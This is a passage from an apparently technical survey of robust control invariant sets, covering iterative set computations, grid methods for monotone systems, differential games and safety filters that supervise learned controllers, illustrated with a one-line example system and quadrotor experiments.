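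The result is also stated for non-convex sets, but it can fail there. Consider next x = 2x + u with |x| ≤ 1, no disturbance, and an input that must be either −1 or 1. With ρ = 0.1, the first step keeps the states with |x| between 0.05 and 0.95. The removed layers are thin enough to meet the stopping test. But from x = 0.5, the next state is either 0 or 2, and neither is in the set. For a problem with obstacles, an engineer should therefore check the final set C by computing one ordinary predecessor set and confirming that C lies inside it.

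A margin can also make the inner method miss a set that has no slack. In the one-line system with disturbances of up to 0.5, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is an RCIS, but the controller has no slack at its ends. With ρ = 0.05, the inner method returns an empty set. An empty result from an inner method therefore does not prove that the system cannot be kept safe.

### Relaxing the limits

Rungger and Tabuada's outer method runs the ordinary iteration and accepts a small violation of the constraints. For a system with n state variables, it stops when n further steps have removed a layer no thicker than ε. It then slightly enlarges each of the last n iterates and takes their union. The resulting set is invariant if the state and input limits are both relaxed by δ = cε, where a linear program gives the constant c in advance.

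For the one-line system, c is 2 because an extra offset doubles before the input can cancel it. With ε = 0.05, the iteration stops at step 5 with a half-width of about 0.741, which the method enlarges to 0.791. The controller can keep the state in the enlarged interval if its input may reach 1.1, but not if the input has a hard limit of 1, because then no RCIS extends beyond 0.7.

A designer with hard limits can tighten them by δ before starting. If the calculation uses |x| ≤ 1.9 and |u| ≤ 0.9, the final half-width is 0.691 and the relaxed limits match the actual limits, |x| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 1.

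The relaxed method always stops, and unlike with the margins, an empty result proves that no RCIS exists. If the result is not empty, it is a set that is invariant under the relaxed limits. The designer can make the relaxation as small as they like, but a smaller relaxation takes more iterations. In the triangle example with an input limit of 100, five steps bring δ down to 8/243, or about 0.03.

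### Growing a set from a seed

The iteration can also run outward from a small RCIS. If C is an RCIS, then C lies inside Pre(C). Since Pre preserves inclusion, Pre(C) lies inside Pre(Pre(C)), so Pre(C) is also an RCIS. Applying Pre repeatedly therefore gives a growing sequence of invariant sets, and an engineer can stop when computing time runs out and use the latest one.

For systems without disturbances, Rungger and Tabuada describe the version of the iteration that starts from the origin alone. Its kth set contains the states that the controller can bring to the origin within k time steps without breaking a constraint. For controllable linear systems whose constraint polytopes contain the origin in their interior, these sets approximate the maximal control invariant set as closely as desired.

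With disturbances, the origin is too small a seed, because the controller cannot hold the state at a single point. In the one-line system, we can use the RCIS from −0.3 to 0.3 as the seed. Each step still changes the half-width from s to (s + 0.7)/2, but the values now rise: 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.65. At 0.65, applying the full input in the opposite direction gives 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, and the disturbance then leaves the next state between 0 and 0.6.

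The table gives the half-widths for the seed and the two kinds of margin, with a scaling factor of 0.95 in Blanchini's stopping test.

| Step | Contractive, λ = 0.9 | Margin, ρ = 0.1 | Seed of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.913 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.775 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.692 | 0.688 (stops) | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.662 (stops) | | 0.688 |

In these few steps, the method with margins produces a set about the same size as the one computed from the seed, but stopping it at step 2 gives no usable set. Smaller margins bring the result closer to 0.7 but take more steps. With ρ = 0.01, the half-width is 0.695 after eight steps.

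This approach requires finding a seed first, and the growing sets may miss part of the maximal RCIS. For example, if the allowed region has two separate parts and the system cannot cross between them, sets grown from a seed in one part never include states in the other.

### Fixing the controller first

A simple control law can supply a seed, sometimes a large one. The rule u = −1.5x turns the one-line system into next x = 0.5x + d and satisfies the input limit as long as |x| ≤ 2/3. From anywhere in that interval, the next state is at most 1/3 + 0.3 = 0.633 from zero, so the first step of the iteration removes nothing. The interval is therefore robust positively invariant under this rule, and it covers about 95% of the maximal RCIS.

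Wang and Axehill prove a general result of this kind for systems with no input left to choose. If the dynamics are exponentially stable, some iterate is bounded, and a closed robust positively invariant set lies inside the constraint set with a positive margin, the iteration stops after finitely many steps, and they give an upper bound on the number of steps. Here the disturbances can push the state no further than 0.6 in the long run, which leaves a margin of 0.067.

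The method covers *linear difference inclusions*, which are linear systems whose matrix A may change at every step within a known family. Such a system could represent a car whose speed or load the designer knows only within a range. Because the system has no input, the computation needs no projection. Each inequality produces one new inequality for every matrix in the family, or for every corner of the family if it is a polytope. The list can still grow exponentially. For example, four inequalities and three matrices can lead to 4 × 3¹⁰, or about 236,000, inequalities after ten steps if nothing removes the redundant ones.

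Wang and Axehill compare three forms of the iteration that earlier researchers had largely studied separately. All three produce the same sets, but they keep different inequalities from one step to the next, and the amount of computation they required in the experiments differed substantially. The best choice depends on the number of matrices, the number of steps needed, and how the program removes redundant inequalities.

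### Grids and monotone systems

For nonlinear systems, an alternative to polytopes is to divide the state space into finitely many cells. The iteration must then stop, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals gives a million cells for three variables and ten billion for five.

Sonmez and colleagues reduce the computation for *monotone* systems, in which a state that is at least as safe as another remains so after both take a step with the same input and disturbance. In adaptive cruise control, a larger gap, a lower speed and a faster car ahead are all safer. If a gap of 30 m is safe at given speeds, so is every larger gap. The computer therefore only needs to store the smallest safe gap for each pair of speeds, which it can find by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The searches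 for different pairs are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

The times below are for a single NVIDIA RTX 5090. The five-variable version of cruise control adds the drive torques of the two cars. The left turns cross oncoming traffic and include no disturbance.

| Test system | State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3 | 10⁹ | 16.9 ms |
| Cruise control | 3 | 10¹⁴ | 7.94 s |
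| Cruise control with torques | 5 | 10⁹ | 143 ms |
| Cruise control with torques | 5 | 10¹¹ | 4.94 s |
| Left turn, waiting for the other car | 3 | 10¹⁴ | 19.2 s |
| Left turn, going first | 3 | 10¹⁴ | 70.0 s |

On the first of these problems, an earlier algorithm for monotone systems did not finish within its 20-minute limit. Sonmez and colleagues improved it for the comparison, and their version took 126 seconds, not counting preparation. The gain is large, but the largest grids still become much coarser as dimension grows, averaging about 46,000 cells per variable with three variables and about 160 with five.

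The method also requires that any state safer than an allowed state is also allowed. The one-line system is monotone, but it has both upper and lower limits. Moving down from x = 2 is safe only as far as −2, so the method does not apply directly. A lane with two edges has the same problem.

At these speeds a car can recompute the set while driving. In a simulated left turn with two oncoming cars, Sonmez and colleagues recompute it whenever an oncoming car's measured speed changes by more than 0.2 m/s. Each recomputation takes 62 to 77 milliseconds on average for 10¹⁰ cells. One set describes waiting for the first car, another describes going ahead of the second, and the controller tries to keep the car in both. As with the two overlapping intervals in the one-line system, the intersection need not be invariant. The controller also penalizes leaving the sets rather than forbidding it, and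 Sonmez and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for it.

### When the model is a neural network

*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* applies a grid to a system whose dynamics are a neural network fitted to data. It tests the method on lane keeping with two state variables. A network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons learns a standard model of a car moving at 6 m/s from a million samples.

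The algorithm looks for a single steering angle that brings every state in a box back into the current set. It propagates the whole box through the network with the steering angle left as an unknown, and solves an optimization problem with continuous and integer variables. If it finds none, it splits the box and tries again, discarding boxes that still fail at the smallest permitted size. The test is conservative because different states in a box might be safe with different steering angles, and because the calculation overestimates where the network can send the box. The final set is therefore invariant for the network model but may be smaller than necessary.

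With steering of up to 5 degrees and a grid of 32 by 32 cells, the calculation stopped at iteration 27, well before the guaranteed maximum of 1,025. It solved 5,478 optimization problems in about seven minutes, at an average of 0.0765 seconds each. A grid twice as fine in each direction gave a larger set and took 48 iterations. With steering of up to 20 degrees, every cell was safe at the first iteration.

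These results hold for the network, and a real car may behave differently. The calculation includes no disturbance, and the paper leaves the mismatch between the network and the model it imitates to future work. Sampled errors were below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but even a small error can push a state on the set's boundary outside, so a set computed without allowance for error gives no guarantee there. An engineer could treat the error as a disturbance and recompute the set, but this requires a proven bound on the error, which sampling does not provide.

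### Learning the set from failures

*Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows the constraints but not the dynamics. The system is linear and has no disturbance. The algorithm runs a controller until it fails, finds the inequality that would have ruled out the failing state and input, and adds it to the algorithm's constraints.

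In the one-line system without disturbance, suppose the controller applies u = −0.5 at x = 1.5 and the state moves to 2.5, beyond the limit of 2. The algorithm solves for a₁ and a₂ so that a₁x + a₂u equals the next state. This move gives 1.5a₁ − 0.5a₂ = 2.5. If the algorithm has also recorded a move from x = 0.5 to x = 1 with no input, then 0.5a₁ = 1. The solution is a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, so the new constraint is 2x + u ≤ 2, which rules out applying u = −0.5 at x = 1.5.

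The algorithm builds a set of state-input pairs, which keeps the information about safe inputs that projection discards. Amine and colleagues prove that it never removes a safe pair. They test it on a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration is the input.

The method learns without a model, but the samples that determine one of its inequalities are also enough to determine A and B completely, after which the ordinary iteration could run without further failures. In the example, a₁ and a₂ are exactly the coefficients of the dynamics. Amine and colleagues acknowledge that the data could be used to identify the model, but argue that their method needs fewer parameters per inequality. Disturbances would introduce errors into either calculation. If d = 0.3 had acted during the failure, the state would have moved to 2.8, and a₂ would have been calculated as 0.4.

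Their claim that the learning ends after finitely many iterations is also too strong. It assumes that, without disturbances, the iteration always stops for linear systems with polytope constraints. Rungger and Tabuada say that it does not always stop, and the one-line system with d = 0 is a counterexample, since its half-widths approach 1 but never reach it. On such a system the learned set is always slightly too large and still contains inputs that lead to failure later. The method also requires repeated failures, with a system reset after each one, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a road.

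### When no set exists

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* gives conditions that guarantee no RCIS exists. Checking them can avoid computing a long sequence of polytopes. The conditions apply to linear systems whose state, input and disturbance sets are convex and compact and contain the origin in their interior.

The test compares how far the disturbances can push the state over k steps with how much of that push the controller can cancel. In the one-line system with disturbances of up to b, a push at the first step doubles at each later step, so k pushes of size b in the same direction add up to b(1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹), or b(2ᵏ − 1). The controller can respond only after the first push, so its inputs can cancel at most 1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ⁻², or 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1. If the difference is greater than the limit of 2, no controller can keep the system within its limits for k steps.

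For b = 0.6, the disturbances add up to 9 over four steps and the inputs can remove 7, which leaves exactly 2. Over five steps, the disturbances add up to 18.6 and the inputs can remove 15. The remaining 3.6 exceeds the limit, which agrees with the ordinary iteration, whose fifth set was empty.

The test rules out any b above 2 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2, 0.714 for k = 3, 0.6 for k = 4 and 0.548 for k = 5. These thresholds approach 0.5, the exact bound above which the maximal RCIS is empty.

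With several state variables, the test replaces these lengths with the extent of each set in a chosen direction. If all the sets are symmetric about the origin, finding one direction in which the accumulated disturbances extend too far proves that no RCIS exists. Each check is a short calculation with no projection. However, the test applies the state limits only at the end of the k steps and ignores earlier violations, so an RCIS may fail to exist even if the test finds no such direction.

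The paper uses this test to derive algebraic conditions in terms of the *eigenvalues* of A, the factors by which the system stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions at each step. It finds that the critical disturbance depends mostly on the size of the eigenvalue when the system is unstable, and more on the shapes of the constraint sets when it is stable.

In the scalar case, if x doubles at each step, widening the limits from 2 to 4 leaves the critical disturbance at 0.5, because the doubling soon carries x past the wider limits too. If x halves at each step instead, the same widening raises the critical disturbance from 2 to 3.

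For a scalar system that grows by a factor a at each step, the critical disturbance is the input limit divided by a, provided the state limits are wide enough. A designer can use this to size an actuator. For example, the one-line system needs an input limit of at least 1.2 to withstand disturbances of up to 0.6, and widening the state limits cannot compensate for a lower input limit.

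## Continuous time: safety as a game, and which player moves first

The iteration of the 1970s advances time in steps, but a car moves continuously, and many vehicle models give a rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), instead of a next state. For these models, control theorists treat safety as a *differential game*, in which the controller and the imaginary opponent who picks the disturbance both influence the state at every instant. Bernhard (2013), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, traces the subject to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion in the early 1950s.

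The one-line system has a continuous counterpart:

dx/dt = x + u + d, with |x| ≤ 2, |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.6.

With no input and no disturbance, an offset grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each unit of time.

### The worst margin to failure

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) starts from a function l(x) that is zero or positive exactly when x satisfies the constraints. One such function is the distance to the nearest limit, which in the example gives l(x) = 2 − |x|. Each trajectory's score is the lowest value of l along it, so a negative score means that the state broke a limit at some moment, even if it came back later.

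The controller maximizes this score and the opponent minimizes it. The *value function* V(x) is the score from x when both play optimally, which is the worst margin to failure under the best control. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, which Fisac and colleagues identify with the maximal RCIS.

To compute V, they first give the game a fixed end time T and write V(x, t) for the worst margin from time t onward. Over a short interval, this margin is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the worst margin from the state that the system reaches next. Letting the interval shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

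min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of [∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d)] } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

- The term l(x) − V(x, t) can never be negative, because the worst margin over a period cannot exceed the margin at its start. It is zero where the present moment is already the worst one.
- The term ∂V/∂t is the change in V at a fixed state as time passes and less of the game remains.
- The product ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. The controller picks u to make it large, and the opponent, knowing u, picks d to make it small.
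- The outer minimum requires at least one of the two terms to be zero. Where the worst moment lies ahead, the second term is zero, so V stays constant along a trajectory on which both sides play their best.
- At the end time no future remains, so V equals the present margin.

The equation has the same structure as the set iteration. The comparison with l(x) corresponds to intersecting with the constraint set, and the maximum and minimum correspond to computing the predecessor set.

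In the example, the best input at a positive x is −1 and the worst disturbance is 0.6, so x changes at the rate x − 0.4. If |x| ≤ 0.4, the controller can stop the offset from growing, and V = 2 − |x|. A larger offset keeps growing under the worst disturbance, and with time τ left, V = 1.6 − (|x| − 0.4) exp(τ). At x = 1 with one unit of time left, V is about −0.03, because the state reaches the limit of 2 after 0.98 units. The interval where V ≥ 0 has half-width 0.99 for τ = 1, 0.62 for τ = 2 and 0.41 for τ = 5, and the half-width approaches 0.4 as τ grows.

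### Value functions that jump or go flat

With an infinite horizon, V is 1.6 at x = 0.4 and −∞ immediately beyond it. V therefore jumps at the edge of the safe set, and an engineer cannot find that edge by looking for V = 0. Fisac and colleagues state in a proof that the infinite-horizon value function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded. That is true over a finite horizon, but here the slope outside the safe set is eᵀ when T units of time remain, which grows without limit as T increases.

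Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* that without discounting, the value function can be discontinuous and the equation can have several solutions. A common remedy is to multiply the margin at time t by e^(−λt), so that later margins count for less. This doesn't change the sign of any margin, so the safe set stays the same.

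Taking λ = 2 in the example gives V = −(|x| − 0.4)²/6.4 from the edge of the safe set out to the limits, with no jump. But V is now zero everywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, because the discount shrinks every positive margin towards zero over time. As Choi and colleagues point out, a flat function is good for finding the maximal set, but a controller can't use it to detect when a state inside the set is near the edge.

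In *Existence and characterization of the values of two player differential games*, Bettiol, Quincampoix and Vinter give a condition that rules out such jumps in a related class of games with state constraints. If the player who minimizes the cost can always steer inward at the boundary of the constraint set, the game's lower value is Lipschitz continuous and is the unique solution of the corresponding equation. In the example, the controller cannot do this at x = 2, because the state moves outward even under its strongest input.

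As with the set iteration, the cost of a grid in many dimensions is one reason researchers train neural networks to approximate value functions.

### Which way the state moves at the boundary

An engineer can also test a candidate set without solving for V. In continuous time, the state has to cross the boundary to leave the set, so the engineer only needs to check states on the boundary. In discrete time, the RCIS condition has to be checked at every state in the set, because a single step can take the system from the interior to outside the set.

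Suppose a smooth function h is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, with a nonzero slope at the boundary. Choi and colleagues give this condition for robust invariance:

*For every* x on the boundary, *there is* an input u such that *for every* d in D, ∂h/∂x · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0.

The product is the rate at which h changes, so the condition requires some input that keeps the state from moving outward whatever the disturbance. With no input or disturbance, the condition reduces to Nagumo's theorem. In the example, for an interval of half-width r, the worst outward speed at the top end under full opposing input is r − 1 + 0.6, which is zero or less exactly when r ≤ 0.4.

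The same calculation can be done with two state variables for the unit mass approaching a wall, which needs a distance of v²/2 to stop without a disturbance. If a disturbing force of up to 0.6 can push it towards the wall, the controller can count on a net braking force of only 0.4, and the mass needs 1.25v². At a speed of 2, this raises the required distance from 2 to 5. Let h be the distance to the wall minus 1.25v². On the boundary, where h = 0, full braking against the worst disturbance makes h change at the rate −v + 2.5 × 0.4v = 0, so the mass moves along the boundary until it stops. Under the same disturbance, any weaker braking lets it cross.

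This exact balance is typical of a maximal set. *A Differential Game with One Target and Two Players* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) proves that the best input and the worst disturbance make the speed across the maximal set's boundary zero wherever that boundary is smooth and does not coincide with the boundary of the constraint set. Isaacs called such a surface semi-permeable. At x = 0.4 in the example, the controller can prevent x from rising and the opponent can prevent it from falling.

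A set has no single outward direction at a corner, so the general condition uses the *tangent cone*, the directions in which the state can move without immediately leaving the set. Choi and colleagues note that maximal sets often have corners even when the dynamics are smooth.

### What the opponent may know

In discrete time, the controller moves first at each step, then the disturbance. In continuous time, both act at every instant, so their order has to be defined by rules about what each player may know.

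The standard device is the *non-anticipative strategy*, a rule that maps the controller's whole input signal to a disturbance signal. If two input signals agree up to time s, the disturbances assigned to them must also agree up to time s. The opponent can therefore use past and present inputs but not future ones. For example, the rule "0.6 whenever u is zero or positive, and −0.6 otherwise" qualifies because it depends only on the present input.

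The value V takes the worst such rule and then the best input signal against it. The controller has no useful advance knowledge of the disturbance, because changing its input can change the disturbance at the same instant. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) gives one player this advantage specifically to be conservative.

*A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, 1994) shows what can go wrong when both players use feedback rules that depend on the state. Victor wants to keep the state in a region and Ursula wants to drive it out. In the paper's example, the region is the strip |x| ≤ 1, and a second coordinate rises steadily, so it tracks time. Victor has more influence on x early on. Ursula has more later, when she can force the state out on one side or the other from any position.

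To do this, she has to push hard left from some positions and hard right from others. If her rule must be continuous in the state, it passes through weaker pushes in between, which leaves at least one path through the strip. From some starting points, Victor can steer onto that path while he still has the advantage, but only if he knows her entire future rule, since the path depends on it. Ursula therefore cannot guarantee a win from these points with a continuous rule, but neither can Victor unless he knows the future. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, so a network playing Ursula's role would face the same restriction.

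Cardaliaguet proves that if the players use non-anticipative strategies and a condition due to Isaacs holds, every state in the constraint set belongs to the victory domain of exactly one player.

### Two orders and their names

Viability theory, the study of systems that must stay within constraints, has separate names for the two orders. Aubin (1988), in *Qualitative Differential Games*, had already described games by the constraints that the players' states must satisfy instead of by a cost. In *Differential Games*, a chapter of his book *Viability Theory*, he defines four kinds of set. Each definition requires the velocity to lie in the tangent cone at every state of the set, and they differ in who has to cooperate. With u for the controller's choice and d for the opponent's, the largest sets for the example are:

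| Choices that must keep the state in | Aubin's name | Largest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Some u together with some d | Playability domain | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| For every d, some u | Discriminating domain | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Some u that works for every d | Leading domain | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Every u with every d | Winability domain | none |

A *discriminating kernel* is the largest closed discriminating domain inside the constraint set. In a discriminating domain the controller may choose its input knowing the disturbance, whereas in a leading domain it must commit to one input that works for every disturbance, as in the definition of an RCIS. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, call the corresponding kernel for leading domains the *leadership kernel*.

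Cardaliaguet describes the difference in terms of spies. If Victor has a spy who reports Ursula's current input, he can keep the state in a discriminating domain forever. If Ursula has the spy, Victor can still keep the state within any chosen positive distance of the domain for any chosen length of time. This second result depends on Isaacs' condition.

The single point x = 0 in the example is a discriminating domain but not a leading one, and it shows why the small distance is needed. A controller that knows d stays at zero by choosing u = −d. If the opponent instead responds to u with d = 0.6 when u ≥ 0 and d = −0.6 when u < 0, the state moves away from zero at a speed of at least 0.6 whatever the input. The controller can immediately push the state back and, by switching quickly enough, keep it as close to zero as it likes.

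The literature uses these names inconsistently. Rungger and Tabuada call the maximal RCIS the "discriminating kernel", but their players move in the opposite order to Aubin's. Fisac and colleagues also use the term with the opposite order, since their opponent reacts to the controller. Hochart's *Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (2019) calls sets of this kind "dominions" and notes that they coincide with the discriminating and leadership domains of viability theory.

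### When the order makes no difference

Isaacs' condition states that, for every state x and every direction p,

max over u of min over d of [p · f(x, u, d)] = min over d of max over u of [p · f(x, u, d)].

The opponent chooses second on the left side, and the controller chooses second on the right. The left side cannot exceed the right, because a player does at least as well choosing second as choosing first. Hochart defines a lower and an upper game in the same way, according to which player adapts to the other, and their values are equal when Isaacs' condition holds.

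The condition holds whenever the input and the disturbance contribute separately to the motion, so that f(x, u, d) = g(x, u) + k(x, d). The best u then depends only on the first term and the worst d only on the second, so neither player benefits from knowing the other's choice. Every linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu + d has this form. Fisac and colleagues assume separate contributions and note that giving the non-anticipative strategies to the controller instead of the disturbance would not change their solution.

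In the example, the worst disturbance at x = 0.4 is d = 0.6 whether the opponent picks it before or after the input. The controller's best input is −1 whether or not it knows d. Both orders therefore give a half-width of 0.4.

The condition can fail when the disturbance changes the effect of the input. Suppose dx/dt = x + d·u, where |u| ≤ 1 and d is either 1 or −1, as for an actuator whose direction may reverse at any time. A controller that knows d can always push towards zero and keep the state between −1 and 1. If the opponent chooses d in response to the input, it can make any nonzero input push the state away from zero, so the controller can hold the state only at x = 0, by applying no input.

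### A controller that acts at intervals

A digital controller reads the state, computes an input and holds it until the next reading. If the step has length h, the simplest approximation to the continuous example is

next x = x + h(x + u + d).

With h = 1 this becomes next x = 2x + u + d, which is the one-line system. Its maximal RCIS was empty for disturbances of up to 0.6, although in continuous time the controller can keep x within an interval of half-width 0.4.

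For a step of length h, the iteration turns a half-width s into (s + 0.4h)/(1 + h), and the half-widths fall towards 0.4 for every h. But if the controller does not know d, each set must also be at least as wide as the spread of one step's disturbance, which requires s ≥ 0.6h. An invariant interval therefore exists only if 0.4 ≥ 0.6h, or h ≤ 2/3. A controller that knows the current d can subtract it, so the condition s ≥ 0.6h does not apply.

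| Step length h | Largest push in one step, 0.6h | Half-width, d unseen | Half-width, d seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | empty | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | empty | 0.4 |

Input and disturbance contribute separately in every row, so Isaacs' condition holds throughout, but the difference remains. The condition applies to the players' choices in one direction at a time. In continuous time, only an upward disturbance is dangerous at the upper edge of an interval, and the controller can prepare for it. Over a long step, however, the controller must choose a single input that keeps the state from crossing either edge.

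The formula for the next state ignores growth within the step. Solving the differential equation exactly, with the input held constant, replaces h by eʰ − 1. The set then remains invariant only for h up to about 0.51, so the approximate formula makes the controller look safer than it is for steps between 0.51 and 0.67.

A shorter step also lets the controller tolerate a larger disturbance. In the simple approximation, an invariant set exists for disturbances of up to 1/(1 + h) if the controller does not know d. This limit is 0.5 for h = 1, as found earlier, and 0.91 for h = 0.1, and it approaches the input limit of 1 as the step shrinks. An engineer who finds an empty set can therefore try a faster controller, or measure the disturbance one or more steps in advance, before buying a stronger actuator.

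The order in which the players move matters less as the steps get shorter. *Limit value of dynamic zero-sum games with vanishing stage duration* proves a related result for games in which the players act at discrete times while the state evolves continuously, showing that the values converge as the intervals shrink to zero. For a digital controller with a fixed step, however, an engineer has to use the order that matches the information the controller has when it acts.

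The order of moves matters in an algorithm by Cardaliaguet and colleagues. They divide time into steps of length h and repeatedly remove states, keeping a state only if for every disturbance some input leads back into the current set. This is the fixed-point iteration with the last two quantifiers swapped. They also slightly enlarge the set of possible next states to cover the approximation error. The resulting sets always contain the discriminating kernel of the continuous system and converge to it as h goes to zero.

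In the example, with 3.6 as the bound on the speed within the limits, the algorithm gives a half-width of 0.4 + 1.8h. This is 0.418 for h = 0.01, 0.58 for h = 0.1, and 1.66 for h = 0.7. However, a controller that acts at intervals of 0.7 without knowing d has no invariant set. The result is a correct outer bound on the continuous kernel, but it cannot certify that digital controller.

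## From 2017: supervising a learned controller with a worst-case set

A supervisor, or *safety filter*, is a program between a learned controller and the actuators that either passes on the controller's input or replaces it. It relies on a precomputed RCIS and repeats four operations at every time step:

1. Measure the state x and read the learned controller's input u.
2. Find every next state that u could lead to, over all d in D.
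3. If all of these states lie in the set, apply u.
4. If any of them lies outside, apply an input that keeps the next state in the set for every d. Such an input exists because x is in the set.

The clipped rule u = −1.2x fails in the one-line system under a constant disturbance of 0.3, but a supervisor that uses the maximal RCIS, −0.7 to 0.7, prevents the failure. Its replacement input brings 2x + u as close to zero as possible. From 0, the state again goes to 0.3 and then 0.54, where the controller's output is too weak to keep the state in the set, so the supervisor applies −1. The state then goes to 0.38, 0.604, 0.508 and 0.316, and it never passes 0.7.

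The proof that this works does not depend on how the controller chooses u. Whether the supervisor applies u or replaces it, the next state is in the set, and the same argument applies at the next step. The controller can therefore be a network of any size, and can be untrained, faulty or still learning. Fisac and colleagues call this property modularity. The guarantee requires that the system starts in the set, that the supervisor measures the state correctly, and that the disturbance stays within D. It covers only the limits, so a supervised car could still drive badly while staying in its lane.

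In continuous time, the state can leave the set only through its boundary, so the learned controller can do anything inside the set and the supervisor needs to act only at the boundary. In Fisac and colleagues' version of this rule, the learned controller acts while the value function V is positive, and the safe input replaces its output otherwise. Where V jumps at the boundary, as in the continuous example, a supervisor that waits for V to reach zero acts too late, so it has to test whether the state is at the boundary instead.

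A digital supervisor cannot wait until the state reaches the boundary before it intervenes. In a single step of the one-line system, the input u = 1 can take the state from 0, the middle of the set, to 1.3, which is outside it.

The supervisor must also choose among the safe inputs. At x = 0.54 it could apply −0.68, the safe input closest to the controller's output, or −1. Both are safe if the disturbance never exceeds 0.3. If it is actually 0.35, applying −0.68 takes the state to 0.75, outside the set, while applying −1 takes it to 0.43. Fisac and colleagues use the stronger correction for this reason.

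### Estimating the disturbance bound from data

Engineers often do not know D, so Fisac and colleagues estimate it while the robot operates. They treat the error of an approximate model as a disturbance d(x), an unknown but fixed function of the state. They measure this error by subtracting the predicted acceleration from the observed acceleration.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function. Here it uses these measurements to estimate d(x) at states that the robot has not visited. It gives a normal distribution for d(x) at each state, with a standard deviation that is small near previous measurements and larger elsewhere. The designer chooses a probability p, and the bound at each state is the central range that contains d(x) with that probability. For p = 0.95, this is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. A grid calculation then finds the safe set for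 these bounds.

Suppose that, for the one-line system, the estimated disturbance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15 at every state. The designer's choice of bound then has these consequences:

| Bound on the disturbance | Probability that it holds at a given state | Maximal RCIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (1 standard deviation) | 68% | −0.85 to 0.85 |
| 0.3 (2 standard deviations) | 95% | −0.7 to 0.7 |
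| 0.45 (3 standard deviations) | 99.7% | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 0.6 (4 standard deviations) | 99.99% | empty |

Widening the bound strengthens the claim but shrinks the set it applies to, eventually leaving the set empty. More data can both strengthen the claim and enlarge the set. If further measurements reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the interval from −0.7 to 0.7 corresponds to three standard deviations instead of two.

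The percentages apply to one state at a time, but safety depends on the bound holding at many states. If the errors at 25 points on the boundary were independent, a 95% bound would hold at all of them with a probability of 28%. The real probability is higher because errors at neighboring states are usually similar, but a 95% bound does not mean a 95% chance of staying safe. However, a disturbance outside the bound is not always harmful, because it may push the system away from danger.

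Fisac and colleagues also prove that the bound does not have to hold everywhere. Each set of states where V is at least some nonnegative number is an RCIS. In the continuous example, these sets include the intervals from −r to r with r between 0 and 0.4. If the real disturbance exceeds 0.6 only where |x| is greater than 0.3, the controller can still keep the state between −0.3 and 0.3, as long as the supervisor intervenes before |x| exceeds 0.3.

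### Checking the bound during flight

Their strongest test calculates the probability that the bound holds everywhere along at least one such boundary between the current state and the edge of the safe set. The supervisor takes over when this probability falls below a threshold. The numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points efficiently, so in flight they used a local test that needed less computation. It calculates the probability that the bound holds at the current state, given the latest measurements.

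Suppose the bound is ±0.3 and new measurements shift the estimated mean from 0 to 0.2, while the standard deviation stays at 0.15. The probability that the bound holds at that state falls from 95% to about 75%. With a threshold of 80%, the supervisor would take over even if the state were well inside the safe set. The local test gives only a minimum probability that the safe input maintains or increases V at that moment, so it does not guarantee safety over the whole flight.

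Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on small quadrotors. The safety model had two state variables, altitude and vertical velocity, and the limits were the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights of a simple flight controller.

In the first test, all the weights started at zero and the quadrotor was already in the air. The supervisor assumed an error of up to 1.5 m/s² in the acceleration and did not update this bound. The quadrotor fell until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the supervisor applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while, control switched rapidly between the two controllers, which slowed the learning because the algorithm received no data on the results of its own commands when the supervisor intervened. After about 40 seconds, the learned controller made the quadrotor climb towards its target,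 and by 60 seconds the quadrotor roughly followed a path between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The supervisor then intervened only during fast descents, and the quadrotor never crashed.

In the second test, the system updated the bound during flight. The first update used 10 seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the supervisor kept it from descending. An update based on 20 seconds of data gave a smaller set, though still larger than the original, and the quadrotor resumed its path without further interventions of this kind.

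The third test used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a floor fan that the model did not include. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the supervisor still enforced its safe set. With the check, the quadrotor detected the discrepancy and avoided the area near the fan.

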